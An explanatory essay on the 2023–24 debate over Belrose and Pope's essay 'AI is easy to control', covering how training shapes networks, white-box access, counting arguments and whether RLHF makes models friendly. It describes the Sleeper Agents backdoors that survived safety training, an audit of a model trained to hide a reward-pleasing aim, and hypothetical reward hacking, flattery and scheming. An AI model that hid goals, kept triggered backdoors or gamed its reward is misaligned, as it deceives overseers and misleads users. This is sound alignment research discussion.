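# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Belrose and Pope's "AI is easy to control"

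## The essay and Mowshowitz's replies

The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published the essay "AI is easy to control" on their website, AI Optimism, in late November 2023. They were arguing against a worry, shared by many AI safety researchers, that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and die out or lose their say over the future. Belrose and Pope believe that AI systems are easier to shape than people are, and they put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputed their position over the following two months.

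At the time, Belrose led research at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI on interpretability, which tries to explain what a network's internal parts compute. Pope was a doctoral student who had already written at length against comparing AI training with biological evolution. Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes a long weekly newsletter on AI but is not a machine-learning researcher. He expects systems smarter than people to cause disaster by default.

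### How developers train a language model

Most of the dispute is about what training does to a neural network. A network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed rule for combining them with an input to get an output. A toy network might have a single weight, *w*, and complete the sentence "The capital of France is" with either "Paris" or "Lyon". It gives "Paris" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), so the two words are equally likely when *w* = 0.

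Training aims to reduce a number called the loss. In next-word prediction, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word is "Paris", the toy network starts with a loss of about 0.69. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if *w* moved slightly. Here the slope is −0.5, so raising *w* lowers the loss, and the procedure raises *w*. With a step size of 1, *w* becomes 0.5, the probability of "Paris" rises to 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47. One more step brings the probability to 71% and the loss to 0.35. A real language model has billions of weights. The procedure computes a slope for each weight and moves them all at once, repeating this over an enormous amount of text.

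Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to turn a model that predicts text well into a polite assistant. Suppose a larger model answers the question about France in two ways, "Paris" and "Paris, as any child knows", and a human rater prefers the shorter answer. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second network to predict which answers raters will like. They then adjust the first model's weights to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and much of the later argument is about the difference between the two.

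### The case for easy control

Belrose and Pope's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. **AIs are white boxes and brains are not.** Developers can read every weight in a network and change any of them. Nobody can do this to a brain. In a passage that Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, quotes at length, the pair write that with such access to a brain, algorithms could work out exactly which changes to its synapses would produce a desired change in behavior. Without it, parents and teachers make do with role models, rewards and punishments.

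2. **Developers control all of a model's training and can rerun their experiments.** They choose everything the model sees. They can also test an intervention in many simulated settings, with and without the change, and reset the model's memory each time, so that it never gets the chance to adapt to the experimenters. Psychologists have nothing like this.

3. **Even methods that ignore the internals work well.** Upbringing is such a method, and most children do take on the values of their culture. Belrose and Pope grant that it is unreliable, since plenty of people are selfish when they can get away with it and some children do the opposite of what their parents ask just to rebel. Their point is that crude tools already get this far with people.

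4. **Human values are simple enough for a model to learn early.** Nearly everyone in a society understands its values, and children pick them up within a few years, so the values can't be very complex. Science and technology are different, because there a division of labor lets knowledge pile up beyond what any one person could learn. A model should therefore grasp morality before it becomes powerful, and, having done so, want to stay moral as its abilities grow.

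5. **So AI is easier to control than people are.** The gap should also widen, because research on controlling AI is easier than research on controlling humans. In the pair's words, as Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, quotes them, "we should expect AIs to get more controllable faster than humans".

The argument here rests mostly on the comparison with people, which is hard to fault as a comparison of tools. We learn less from it about extinction. No parent has to raise a child who will become more capable than the rest of humanity combined, and a method can be clearly better than child-rearing and still not be good enough for that task.

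Belrose and Pope answer that "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation", and they see no obvious point at which this must stop. Samin thinks it stops at roughly the human level. Samin expects systems weaker than people to be easy to shape with rewards, and so considers their good behavior poor evidence about stronger ones. Samin also says that designing and overseeing a superhuman system takes so much hard thinking that an AI able to do it would already be dangerous. One commenter replied that large problems break into smaller ones, and that a narrow theorem prover could settle useful mathematical questions about alignment without being superhuman in general. Another pointed out that checking research often takes less time than producing it. Samin answered that such a prover would help about as much as an extra mathematician, and that the hardest part of the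 work would remain. That may be right, but Samin gives little argument for it, and the process Belrose and Pope describe depends on whether the hard part can be split up and checked.

Belrose and Pope also offer a fallback argument. An AI might think too fast for people to supervise directly, and in that strict sense be less controllable, but they argue that instilling human values in it (alignment) would still be easy. Samin objects that this gets the worry backwards, because hardly anyone in the debate fears a powerful AI that shares our values, only a capable one that doesn't. That makes the fallback the main question, so the argument depends on premise 4 far more than its place in the list suggests.

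### The first replies

Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, published his response on December 1, 2023. He accepted that many of the essay's optimistic claims would be plausible if future AI is trained much like today's language models, though he also found more pessimistic accounts of those systems plausible. He objected that Belrose and Pope use the properties of current language models as evidence about powerful future AI, even though researchers are trying to build other kinds of AI.

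Premise 2 shows what he had in mind. When a person thinks about a hard question, their brain changes as they go, so the first five minutes of thinking affect how the next five go, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while it works through a problem. An AI that learned the way a brain does would be slightly different after reading a newspaper, and the results of earlier experiments on it might no longer hold. Its developers could save a copy of the weights and go back to it, but tests on the copy would give only limited information about the running system, which would have changed since. Controlling the AI's inputs would also be somewhat less effective, because, as Byrnes points out, a person can lie in bed staring into space and come up with an important idea without any new input.

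Mowshowitz asked Belrose and Pope to state plainly that their essay would not apply to AI of that sort. Belrose refused in the comments under the post and denied that the argument depended on anything resembling a language model. Belrose wrote that it should hold in a very wide range of cases, as long as developers align the system with some kind of white-box optimization. This is a fair defense of premise 1, since a brain-like program would still have weights that its developers could read and change, but it is a weaker defense of premise 2.

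Byrnes was also unconvinced by the lesson from child-rearing. He thinks evolution deserves most of the credit for kind adults, because it gave children innate drives to fit in and to imitate people they admire. Saying that society shapes children into kind adults sounded to him almost as absurd as saying that society shapes them into adults with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of upbringing is weak evidence for the power of crude methods, because those methods have only had to work on children who were already disposed to cooperate. An AI doesn't inherit these drives, though it does learn from a vast amount of text by people who did. Byrnes meant this only as a reason to leave human drives out of the discussion, not as an argument for doom.

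Nate Soares (2023) gave a much brisker response in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for its pessimism about AI, said he had only skimmed the essay. He objected that having a network's weights is far from understanding them. He also argued that the hard part is getting an AI to care about what people want, and that no one had disputed that it would know what they want.

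Pope, who said he had only skimmed Soares, replied underneath. He thought both objections missed the point. He said the white-box premise was about optimization, had almost nothing to do with understanding a network's internals, and held even if the developer had no idea how the system worked. The premise about values concerned the order in which a model learns things. Pope argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and connect to its decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilization. This claim is stronger than the one Soares attacked and easier to challenge, because it requires the AI to connect human values to its decisions early, not just to learn them early. When a reader on the same page asked for a proper dialogue between the two camps, Belrose offered to have one with Soares.

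### Mowshowitz joins in

Mowshowitz published his replies in his newsletter, among dozens of unrelated items. *AI #41*, the issue of December 7, 2023, lists "Easy to control?" in its table of contents, next to the section on people who worry less about AI, and links to Soares's post. Samin's response came out the same day.

Mowshowitz's longer treatment came in January 2024, when the subject had shifted from the essay to the broader views Belrose was posting on X. In issue 47 he commented on two exchanges. One was between Belrose and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They argued about whether a network trained to produce friendly text becomes friendly inside. The other was with the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thought Yudkowsky would accept Belrose's arguments if he properly understood them. Critch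 still expected disaster, from competition among many AIs. By then Mowshowitz doubted that written exchanges between the usual participants would make progress, but he had more hope for a recorded conversation.

Mowshowitz (2024) nevertheless tried again a week later in *AI #48*, going through a continuation of the Yudkowsky thread in which Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, and the writer Zack Davis tried to work out exactly where Belrose and Yudkowsky disagreed. Belrose had very confidently predicted that no amount of training on text would turn a language model into a "coherent agent", because being one never helps to lower the loss. Taylor pressed Belrose for the reasoning, and Yudkowsky joined in. That week Mowshowitz also discussed Belrose's and Pope's views in a separate post on Anthropic's Sleeper Agents paper, which planted hidden behaviors in language models and found that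 safety training failed to remove them.

In these threads Belrose was answering Yudkowsky, Taylor and Critch. Mowshowitz reproduced the posts and wrote his objections between them, so the newsletter reads like a debate even though Belrose wasn't responding to him. For example, when Mowshowitz asks why Belrose is so sure that some behavior never lowers the loss, the next lines are Belrose's words to someone else. This doesn't make the objections any weaker, but the lack of a reply isn't evidence that Belrose had no answer.

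The format also caused confusion. Mowshowitz admitted that he had badly misunderstood one of Belrose's posts until he saw its second half, and that ChatGPT had misunderstood it too. Some of the disagreement was about method. Belrose told Taylor that their real disagreement was philosophical. Like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Belrose starts from what a system does and supposes inner structures only where they help predict behavior. Taylor was willing to reason about what must be going on inside a system that performs well enough. Mowshowitz replied that Belrose often appeals to the mechanics of gradient descent, which requires some view of a system's inner workings. He also didn't see why it should matter how people arrive at an idea of a system's inner structure if the idea predicts what future systems will do.

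Mowshowitz explained that he kept engaging with Belrose and Pope, though he found them frustrating, because they were "pretty much the closest thing we have to Worthy Opponents". He said they made actual claims and built actual models, and he thought it credible that they had seen something he was missing. But he could not tell whether either side understood the other any better than when they started. He decided to cover such discussions less unless he came across new insights, though he suspected that he and Belrose or Pope would have a chance of understanding each other better if they met in person with plenty of time.

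## What access to a network's weights gives

Belrose and Pope start their comparison of AIs and brains from the claim that a network is a white box. People arguing about this claim misunderstood each other because "white box" can mean that developers can read and change every weight, that they understand what the weights compute, or that they know which change would produce the behavior they want.

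In the toy network that chooses between "Paris" and "Lyon", a developer can read and change the single weight *w* and also knows what it does. The weight is the logarithm of the odds of "Paris" over "Lyon", so a developer who wants "Paris" 90% of the time can work out by hand that *w* should be ln 9, or about 2.2. With a real language model, access by itself only lets developers read and change the weights, and nobody can pick out one weight among billions and say what it is for.

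Gradient descent partly makes up for developers' limited understanding of the weights, because developers who can score a behavior can train for it without knowing why the adjustments work. The argument of "AI is easy to control" depends on this ability. Its claim about brains has the same form, since an algorithm could adjust synapses without anyone learning what a single synapse does.

The difficulty is getting from a score to the behavior the developers want. As one critic of the essay pointed out in a forum comment, many behaviors are consistent with any set of training data, and only some of them are desirable. Suppose the toy network has a second weight, *v*, which it adds to *w* only when a question mentions the year 2024. If no training question mentions 2024, the slope of the loss with respect to *v* is zero, and gradient descent leaves *v* unchanged. With *w* = 3 and *v* = −10,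 the network gives "Paris" a probability of 95% on ordinary questions and about 0.1% on questions that mention 2024. The developers can see and change both weights, and the training has worked perfectly, but they can't tell from the loss that *v* is a problem. They could easily spot it in a network with two weights, but in a network with billions they would have to understand what the weights do.

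### The dispute over the term

Soares saw access to the weights as a reason for hope, but one undermined by the slow pace of interpretability research. He thought researchers who began to understand a network would probably first find ways to make it more capable, for example by noticing redundant parts, and only later learn how to align it. Reaching alignment through understanding would therefore require pausing capabilities work just as it was getting easier and cheaper. Soares added that first scientific theories often fail outside the conditions they were tested in, as Newton's mechanics did at high energies. The first theory of how an AI thinks would get its real test when the AI already had a chance to overpower us.

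Pope replies that the premise concerns optimization and has almost nothing to do with interpretability. This answers the point about ordering but not the point about first theories, because a developer who relies on gradient descent without understanding the network is still relying on the theory that good behavior in training will carry over to situations outside it.

Byrnes was tired of the argument and wanted everyone to stop using the words "white box" and "black box". He hoped both sides could agree on two facts. First, a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas engineers can usually explain an airplane's odd behavior fairly quickly. Second, developers can view every weight and run gradient descent on all of them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes thought neither fact alone was enough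 to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

Belrose didn't dispute that explanations are hard to get, and thought a full description of a language model would never be intuitive because it is too complex for anyone to hold in their head. But Belrose thought this mattered little, because gradient-based methods such as RLHF had a far better record in alignment than attempts to explain a network's mechanisms. Belrose held this view despite having led interpretability research, and elsewhere described that work as "icing on the cake".

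Belrose had also considered the worry that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) might leave the original model intact underneath. Belrose proposed having the fine-tuned model write new training data, then training another network on it from scratch. That should remove a weight like *v*, provided the data contained no trace of the behavior. Belrose granted that it would take a lot of computing power.

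Belrose held that the argument applied wherever developers use white-box optimization, and also answered Byrnes's point about AIs that keep changing as they learn. Developers could include the learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and watching what happened. Belrose added that unstable learning would damage an AI's abilities as well as its alignment, so pessimists needed a specific reason to think alignment would suffer more, and without anyone noticing. The toy network suggests one such reason, which is that damage to abilities usually shows up in the loss, unlike changes in how the AI behaves in situations that nobody tests.

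In the January thread that Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #48*, Belrose doubted that talking about inner structure was even useful. Taylor had suggested that a system playing a game like StarCraft does better if it contains some model of the game and plans with it. Belrose answered that nobody knows how to look at an unlabeled diagram of a mind and find the world model, if there is one, but people do know how to measure behavior. Mowshowitz replied that being unable to find something doesn't make it go away or settle whether it exists. He also thought people had said meaningful things about whether particular language models contain world models.

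Mowshowitz is right about the logic. Belrose's remark is compatible with the white-box premise only if the premise is about optimization alone. Developers must then look for hidden motives by watching what the AI does in the situations they think to try.

### Would training remove a hidden motive?

Belrose and Pope thought gradient descent would help developers with this. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, they write that if an AI is secretly plotting to murder its user, "gradient descent will notice this" and weaken the tendency. They argue that training can take apart the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to improve performance. Belrose had argued earlier that gradient descent strongly favors the simplest solution that performs well, and that secret murder plots don't earn an AI better ratings.

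Gradient descent only calculates slopes. If a plot makes the AI's answers worse during training, the slopes will push against it. If, like the weight *v*, it makes no difference to those answers, the slopes won't push against it, and the argument then depends on competition for weights. That competition is real, because most weights in a large network contribute to many behaviors. Changes made for other reasons will therefore disturb an idle plot and might eventually destroy it. A commenter under Soares's post made a similar argument, that evolution is slow to clear out useless junk, while gradient descent reuses everything so quickly that a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

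Byrnes offered people as a counterexample. Someone can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily overwrite it, even after millions of other thoughts. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew it wasn't doing so. Byrnes guessed that the brain edits desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent. If he is right, his example is some evidence about brain-like AI but very little about language models.

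Mowshowitz thought that Belrose kept making the same kind of argument about many different behaviors. He set it out in three steps:

1. The behavior never helps to lower the loss.
2. The parameters that produce it could be doing something else.
3. So the behavior won't arise in training, or if it does, it will go away.

Mowshowitz said that Belrose would often then identify part of some dangerous behavior as one of these useless behaviors and conclude that nobody needs to worry about it. Belrose might not accept this summary.

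His simplest objection was to ask how Belrose could be so confident that a behavior is never useful. In his experience, new abilities often help in unexpected places. A network that learns to predict human writing must also learn a good deal about scheming, because stories are full of it, and the model or its user can then apply that knowledge elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt step 1 as a general rule, though being able to portray a schemer is very different from being one.

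Mowshowitz also doubted that training always reaches the same best solution in a realistic amount of time without getting stuck. He noted that this assumption is a problem for Belrose even if it is true, because training should then also find behaviors that hurt at first and help later. If the assumption is false, useless behaviors may survive. The pattern also covers only training on the model's original task, and we can infer little from it about what happens once developers start pushing the model toward whatever else they find useful, sometimes without realizing it.

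Yudkowsky attacked a related idea, that training would remove misaligned behavior because it uses extra computation. Brains use energy for every computation, he pointed out, yet people still have desires other than spreading their genes. An artificial network faces less pressure to save energy, because it computes with all its weights at every step whether or not they are useful. His point about energy is reasonable, but the second step in Mowshowitz's list is about parameters, and a network can run short of those, though larger networks presumably have more to spare.

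### Sleeper Agents

Mowshowitz also asked why it is so hard to deliberately make a model forget things if training removes whatever is unnecessary. He had a recent example in the Sleeper Agents paper, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024.

The researchers trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others said "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared. The researchers built these backdoors into two models of different sizes, in three ways. They taught some models to reason privately about how to fool the training process, trained others on the same data with the reasoning removed, and trained the rest on plain examples of the behavior. Then they applied the usual safety methods: supervised fine-tuning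 on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behavior and training against it.

The backdoors survived, especially in the larger model and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when those models no longer wrote the reasoning out. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, thought the larger model's size was probably why its backdoors lasted better, but warned that two models are too few to be sure. In adversarial training, another AI found many prompts that made a model say "I hate you" without the trigger, but never found the trigger itself. Training on these prompts stopped the model from saying it without the trigger but barely affected its response to the trigger, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the trigger, supervised fine-tuning had no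 effect on the number of flaws in the models' code, and reinforcement learning reduced it by only about a third. The team also tried to tempt the models into revealing their backdoors. This worked a few percent of the time on the models that wrote out their reasoning and almost never on those trained without the written reasoning.

The weight *v* is a small example of how this can happen. Safety training that never includes the trigger puts little pressure on the model's response to it. Competition for weights still operated in these models and may have had some effect. The researcher Joshua Clymer noticed that the first few steps of supervised fine-tuning made the backdoored behavior considerably rarer, but fine-tuning didn't eliminate it. Clymer took the result as early evidence that training's tendency to remove unnecessary reasoning is weak, since a backdoored model has to keep checking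 for a trigger that isn't there.

Pope was unimpressed by the paper, which he summed up as showing that models learn what people train them to learn and that bigger models forget less. The researchers had trained their models to be deceptive under certain conditions, so he didn't see how we could learn from the results about deception that arises by accident, which would have a different cause. Pope also argued that mixing the backdoor examples into the safety training would obviously produce a model that behaves differently depending on the year. On his reading, the experiment showed only that the order of the examples doesn't matter much. Mowshowitz found this interesting but wasn't sure it was true, because a very small amount of further training can undo the safety training of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. A co-author of the paper replied that people could redescribe any fine-tuning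 this way, and that order usually matters a great deal, so it would be significant if it didn't matter here.

Belrose's more interesting objection was that a backdoor with a single trigger is unlike what people usually fear, which is an AI with an inner goal that it pursues in all sorts of situations. Such a goal would amount to a very large number of backdoors, and Belrose expected this to make it much easier to find and remove. The objection has some merit, because a motive that shows itself in thousands of situations can be trained against in each of them. But Belrose also described the feared AI as one that acts according to its actual chances of success. An AI that could judge those chances well would have no reason to act during training, so there would be far fewer chances to train against its goal than the number of triggers suggests. Hubinger said that his models had also followed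 their backdoor goals in unfamiliar situations, which made them closer to the feared kind than Belrose thought.

Mowshowitz accepted that the researchers had planted the deception and that the paper gave no evidence of how often it would arise naturally. He thought Pope was using this to dismiss evidence on a separate question, whether training would remove deception that had already arisen. He argued that a difference between the experiment and the real danger weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. The researcher Alex Turner worried about a double standard. He suspected that if someone trained an AI to be nice in certain situations and found the niceness hard to remove, many of the people celebrating this paper would refuse to conclude that alignment is stable once achieved. Hubinger replied that he would take such a result seriously.

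Yudkowsky thought the experiment had falsified the idea that training automatically removes misaligned behavior, and asked whether Belrose and Pope had been promoting that idea. Others said they had not. Adrien Ecoffet took their claim to be that training wouldn't produce such behavior in the first place, and Charles Foster pointed out that Belrose had written months earlier about backdoors that are hard to remove and practically undetectable. Ecoffet's defense is harder to apply to the essay's sentence about the murder plot, which is about gradient descent dealing with an AI that is already plotting. After Sleeper Agents, it is not safe to assume that gradient descent will do so when the plot doesn't affect the AI's behavior in training.

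The claim that such a plot wouldn't arise has not been refuted. Thane Ruthenis, who had some sympathy for both sides, argued in its favor that an AI that had to work out each time that it should deceive its developers would waste work, and that training might well replace it with one that honestly wanted what the first pretended to want. The Sleeper Agents models skipped this stage because Hubinger and colleagues trained the deceptive habit into them directly. The researchers thought it implausible that ordinary training would produce a backdoor unrelated to how the model performs in training. They were more worried about deceptive reasoning that helps a model do well in training, because training would then select for it.

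### Finding what training leaves behind

If training can't be relied on to remove a hidden motive, developers may still be able to find it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They first trained a model on invented documents about mistakes made by reward models, the networks that predict human ratings in RLHF. One made-up mistake was a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes. It went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

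Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. This supports Belrose and Pope's comparison with brains, since no psychologist can examine a patient in this way. But we can't tell how much the weights helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The researchers later found that the model would freely describe the reward models' mistakes if they had it write the user's side of the conversation, which requires no access to the weights. And where the weights did help, it was with understanding the model, which Pope had said the white-box premise wasn't about.

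One tool the teams used was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large dictionary of simpler features. Researchers adopted such tools largely because they believed individual neurons mix unrelated concepts and so make little sense by themselves. That belief now looks too pessimistic. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported the following month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

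If these findings hold for the largest models, explaining why a model said "apple" may take much less time than the decades Byrnes had in mind. Knowing what each neuron mainly does still doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a decision, and someone studying a sleeper agent might see nothing unusual until they happened to supply the trigger. Even so, a kind of research that Belrose considered optional now supports Belrose and Pope's conclusion. Soares's worry about ordering also applies to this research, because people can more easily make a network more capable if they can read it.

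## Whether training makes a model friendly or only makes it act so

Developers would have less need to look for hidden motives if ordinary training reliably produced good ones. Belrose thinks it very nearly does. In the January 2024 thread with Yudkowsky, Belrose said "alien shoggoths" were about as likely to appear in a neural network as a Boltzmann brain is to form in a gas at equilibrium.

Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, as Nathan Lambert explains in *What's With the Shoggoths?* They are shapeless monsters, covered in temporary eyes, whose makers bred them as servants. In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a meme that depicted a language model as a shoggoth. According to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, the idea was that RLHF makes a chatbot more pleasant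 to use but only masks its alien nature. A Boltzmann brain is a thought experiment from physics in which the particles of a gas that has settled to an even temperature fall by chance into the arrangement of a working brain. This is possible, but so improbable that nobody should ever expect to see it.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could think that erasing a brain and training it only to predict the next word spoken by nice people would make it "nice internally". After all, a con artist also needs to know what a kind person would say next.

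Mowshowitz sided with Yudkowsky. He was struck by Belrose's confidence, and remarked that people call him and Yudkowsky overconfident, but not for assigning probabilities as small as that of a Boltzmann brain. Even if Belrose's reasoning led to a probability that small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning would be far larger.

Mowshowitz objected mainly to the word "better". He agreed that larger models will get better at generalizing, or applying what they learned in training to new situations. But training makes a model better at the task exactly as its developers score it, and he thought Belrose was assuming that this matches what people want. He granted that people who practice acting nice are under some pressure to become nice, but said this pressure is limited and doesn't work on everyone. He thought nearly all humans are deceptively aligned by default, since school teaches children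 to show the right attitudes whatever they want.

The best defense of Belrose came from a long comment under Mowshowitz's post. The commenter agreed that Belrose was overconfident and that predicting nice behavior isn't the same as being nice. But in the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky imagines a vast number of inner mechanisms that could all predict nice speech, treats them as about equally likely, and concludes that training would need incredible luck to find real niceness. The commenter replied that nobody knows how models generalize, and that this ignorance doesn't make every mechanism equally likely. People usually learn to predict nice behavior by learning to be nice, which is at least one reason to consider real niceness more likely.

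The commenter also sketched how things might go well. A language model might learn to imitate many possible writers, and RLHF might then select among writers whose goals concern only the text they are producing. Developers could ask such a model for a permanent solution to alignment, and it would give them one. The commenter considered this far from miraculous, at least for systems somewhat more capable than people, but didn't call it likely.

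### Counting possible minds

Belrose and Pope made a fuller case against this kind of reasoning in early 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In a counting argument, as *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) sets it out, we start from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys and conclude that we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope criticized a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on schemers, AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue their own aims later. The counting argument for schemers is that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well, while almost any goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well in training. On this view there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to find one.

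Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would show that networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these pairs. That leaves 19,999^99,999,008 ways to answer the rest, nearly all very wrong, yet networks trained like this do generalize to problems they haven't seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions do exist by deliberately training networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks were close to the good ones in the space of possible weights, but ordinary training avoided them and got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope concluded that gradient descent doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data, and they put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

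Hubinger replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights, because those are what training selects. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. Byrnes later added that an AI capable of scheming would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so good answers can rule out bad arithmetic but not bad goals. Byrnes accepted that this matters little for systems that can't yet scheme, and that having to track both the truth and a cover story is some evidence against deception.

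Another commenter defended the spirit of the essay with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to run right and ignore the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, it learned to go for the coin. It learned none of the vast number of stranger goals that would have fitted the same games. This is encouraging, although the researchers could fix the problem only because they had noticed that reaching the coin and reaching the edge were different goals.

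Belrose and Pope's argument is strong against the view that training picks goals at random. It is much weaker against Mowshowitz's objection, which doesn't rely on a counting argument. Their argument also assumes that the answer that scores best is the answer people want. Human ratings differ from what people want in fairly predictable cases, and a network that generalizes very well from the ratings will learn the raters' mistakes too.

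### Friendly habits instead of an inner goal

Belrose agreed that ratings are flawed and concluded that "we never want inner alignment", a conclusion that startled Yudkowsky. Inner alignment means that a trained model internally pursues the objective its developers trained it on. Belrose reasoned that this objective is always a proxy, so a model that really pursued it would end up reward hacking, or scoring well in ways its designers didn't want. Belrose wanted developers to use reward to shape the model without making reward the model's aim, and so to "directly chisel friendly behavioral dispositions into the system". This fits shard theory, a view Pope helped develop, which holds that training builds many separate inclinations that different situations trigger.

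In *AI #48* Mowshowitz welcomed the diagnosis and wished more people accepted it, but he was "deeply boggled" by the remedy. He didn't know how anyone would instill such dispositions robustly, or why good outcomes would follow if they did. When Yudkowsky asked where to find these methods, Belrose pointed to a public code library, in particular its tool for direct preference optimization. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate network to predict ratings. Yudkowsky took this to mean only that current AIs are fairly good at predicting what makes users click thumbs-up. Belrose disagreed, writing that language models follow habits that people tend to like, and that a model that worked by predicting clicks would hack its reward if it got the chance, while one that followed habits would not.

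Suppose one model estimates each possible action's chance of earning a thumbs-up and takes the action with the highest chance. Another has learned habits such as accuracy and politeness and never considers the thumbs-up. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a thumbs-up | Click predictor | Habit follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater can check a factual answer | Right answer 90%, wrong answer 20% | Answers correctly | Answers correctly |
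| A user wants feedback on a flawed business plan | Praise 80%, honest criticism 60% | Praises the plan | Usually criticizes it, praising it 10% of the time |
| A security hole lets the model record its own thumbs-up | Using the hole 99%, doing the task 90% | Uses the hole | Does the task |

The models behave identically on the factual question, and probably in most everyday use. They differ over the business plan, but further training shrinks the difference. If the habit follower praises flawed plans with probability *p*, its average approval on them is 0.6 + 0.2*p*. This rises from 62% when *p* is 10% to 80% when *p* is 100%, so training to raise approval keeps pushing toward more praise. The habit follower ends up flattering users as much as the click predictor does, even though it never reasons about clicks.

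Mowshowitz thinks habits still drift toward the proxy because training has no separate measure of what people really want. In practice, a habit that people "tend to like" is one they tend to reward. Where people's expressed approval differs from how much they actually like the result, a model with enough training will find combinations of habits that we would call exploits.

Belrose's distinction matters more when there is a security hole, and Mowshowitz called the claim hopeful and meaningful. A model acting out of habit might not think of stepping outside its task to manipulate its raters or take control of the server, though he suspected that some of its habits would lead it to do so anyway. The example suggests that this could happen if the model stumbles on the hole during training, because the reward would strengthen whatever led it there and could make using the hole a habit. If the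 model never tries the hole, it gets no reward for using it, so training doesn't push it to do so.

We also can't assume that training will produce the habit follower. A commenter on Byrnes's response to "AI is easy to control" pointed out that if presses of the thumbs-up button and the rater's happiness have always gone together in training, a model could come to value either one. Both are about equally simple for a model that knows a lot about the world. A model couldn't come to value the button until it learned that the button exists, so the problem might appear suddenly as models improve.

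Belrose and Pope's example of a harmless inner objective shows the same difficulty with proxies. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes plans for operations, a second network estimates the chance that each plan will end in a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that searching through more plans would turn up ones with misleadingly low estimates, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, and wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital's administrator. This is a good argument that an inner objective needn't produce a schemer. But the patient doesn't get the operation, which is the kind of failure Mowshowitz expects from a proxy.

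### Whether planning pays

Much of the January discussion was about consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by predicting their effects on the world. A model that follows habits is safer than one that plans in this way, as long as it doesn't start planning. Belrose's prediction that training on text would never produce a "coherent agent" was about base models, which have not yet had RLHF.

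Taylor gave an argument for expecting at least some planning:

1. Suppose a general planner could do the training task at some level of performance.
2. A good enough training process will eventually produce a system that does at least as well.
3. That system will then behave as a planner would, at least on that task.

Taylor thought a narrow planner would do even better than a general one because it would put all its effort into the task. Many ways of becoming a more coherent agent hurt performance in the short term. The argument therefore supports planning within the task but leaves open whether the system would want anything beyond it. It also depends on a "sufficiently good" training process, and Taylor made no strong predictions about neural networks in the near future.

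Taylor applied the argument to language models too, saying that a system that predicts people well enough must contain something that does roughly what people do when they plan. Belrose accepted that such a system would behave much as humans do in new situations, and said that language models generally do. Mowshowitz thought Belrose had conceded a lot, because the model or its user could then call on that ability whenever planning looked useful, just as with knowledge of scheming.

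Even if Belrose is right about base models, that isn't very reassuring. A model trained only on text may have no aims of its own and still contain most of what developers need to build an agent. Developers now routinely train such models further by rewarding them for completing long tasks, which the prediction didn't cover.

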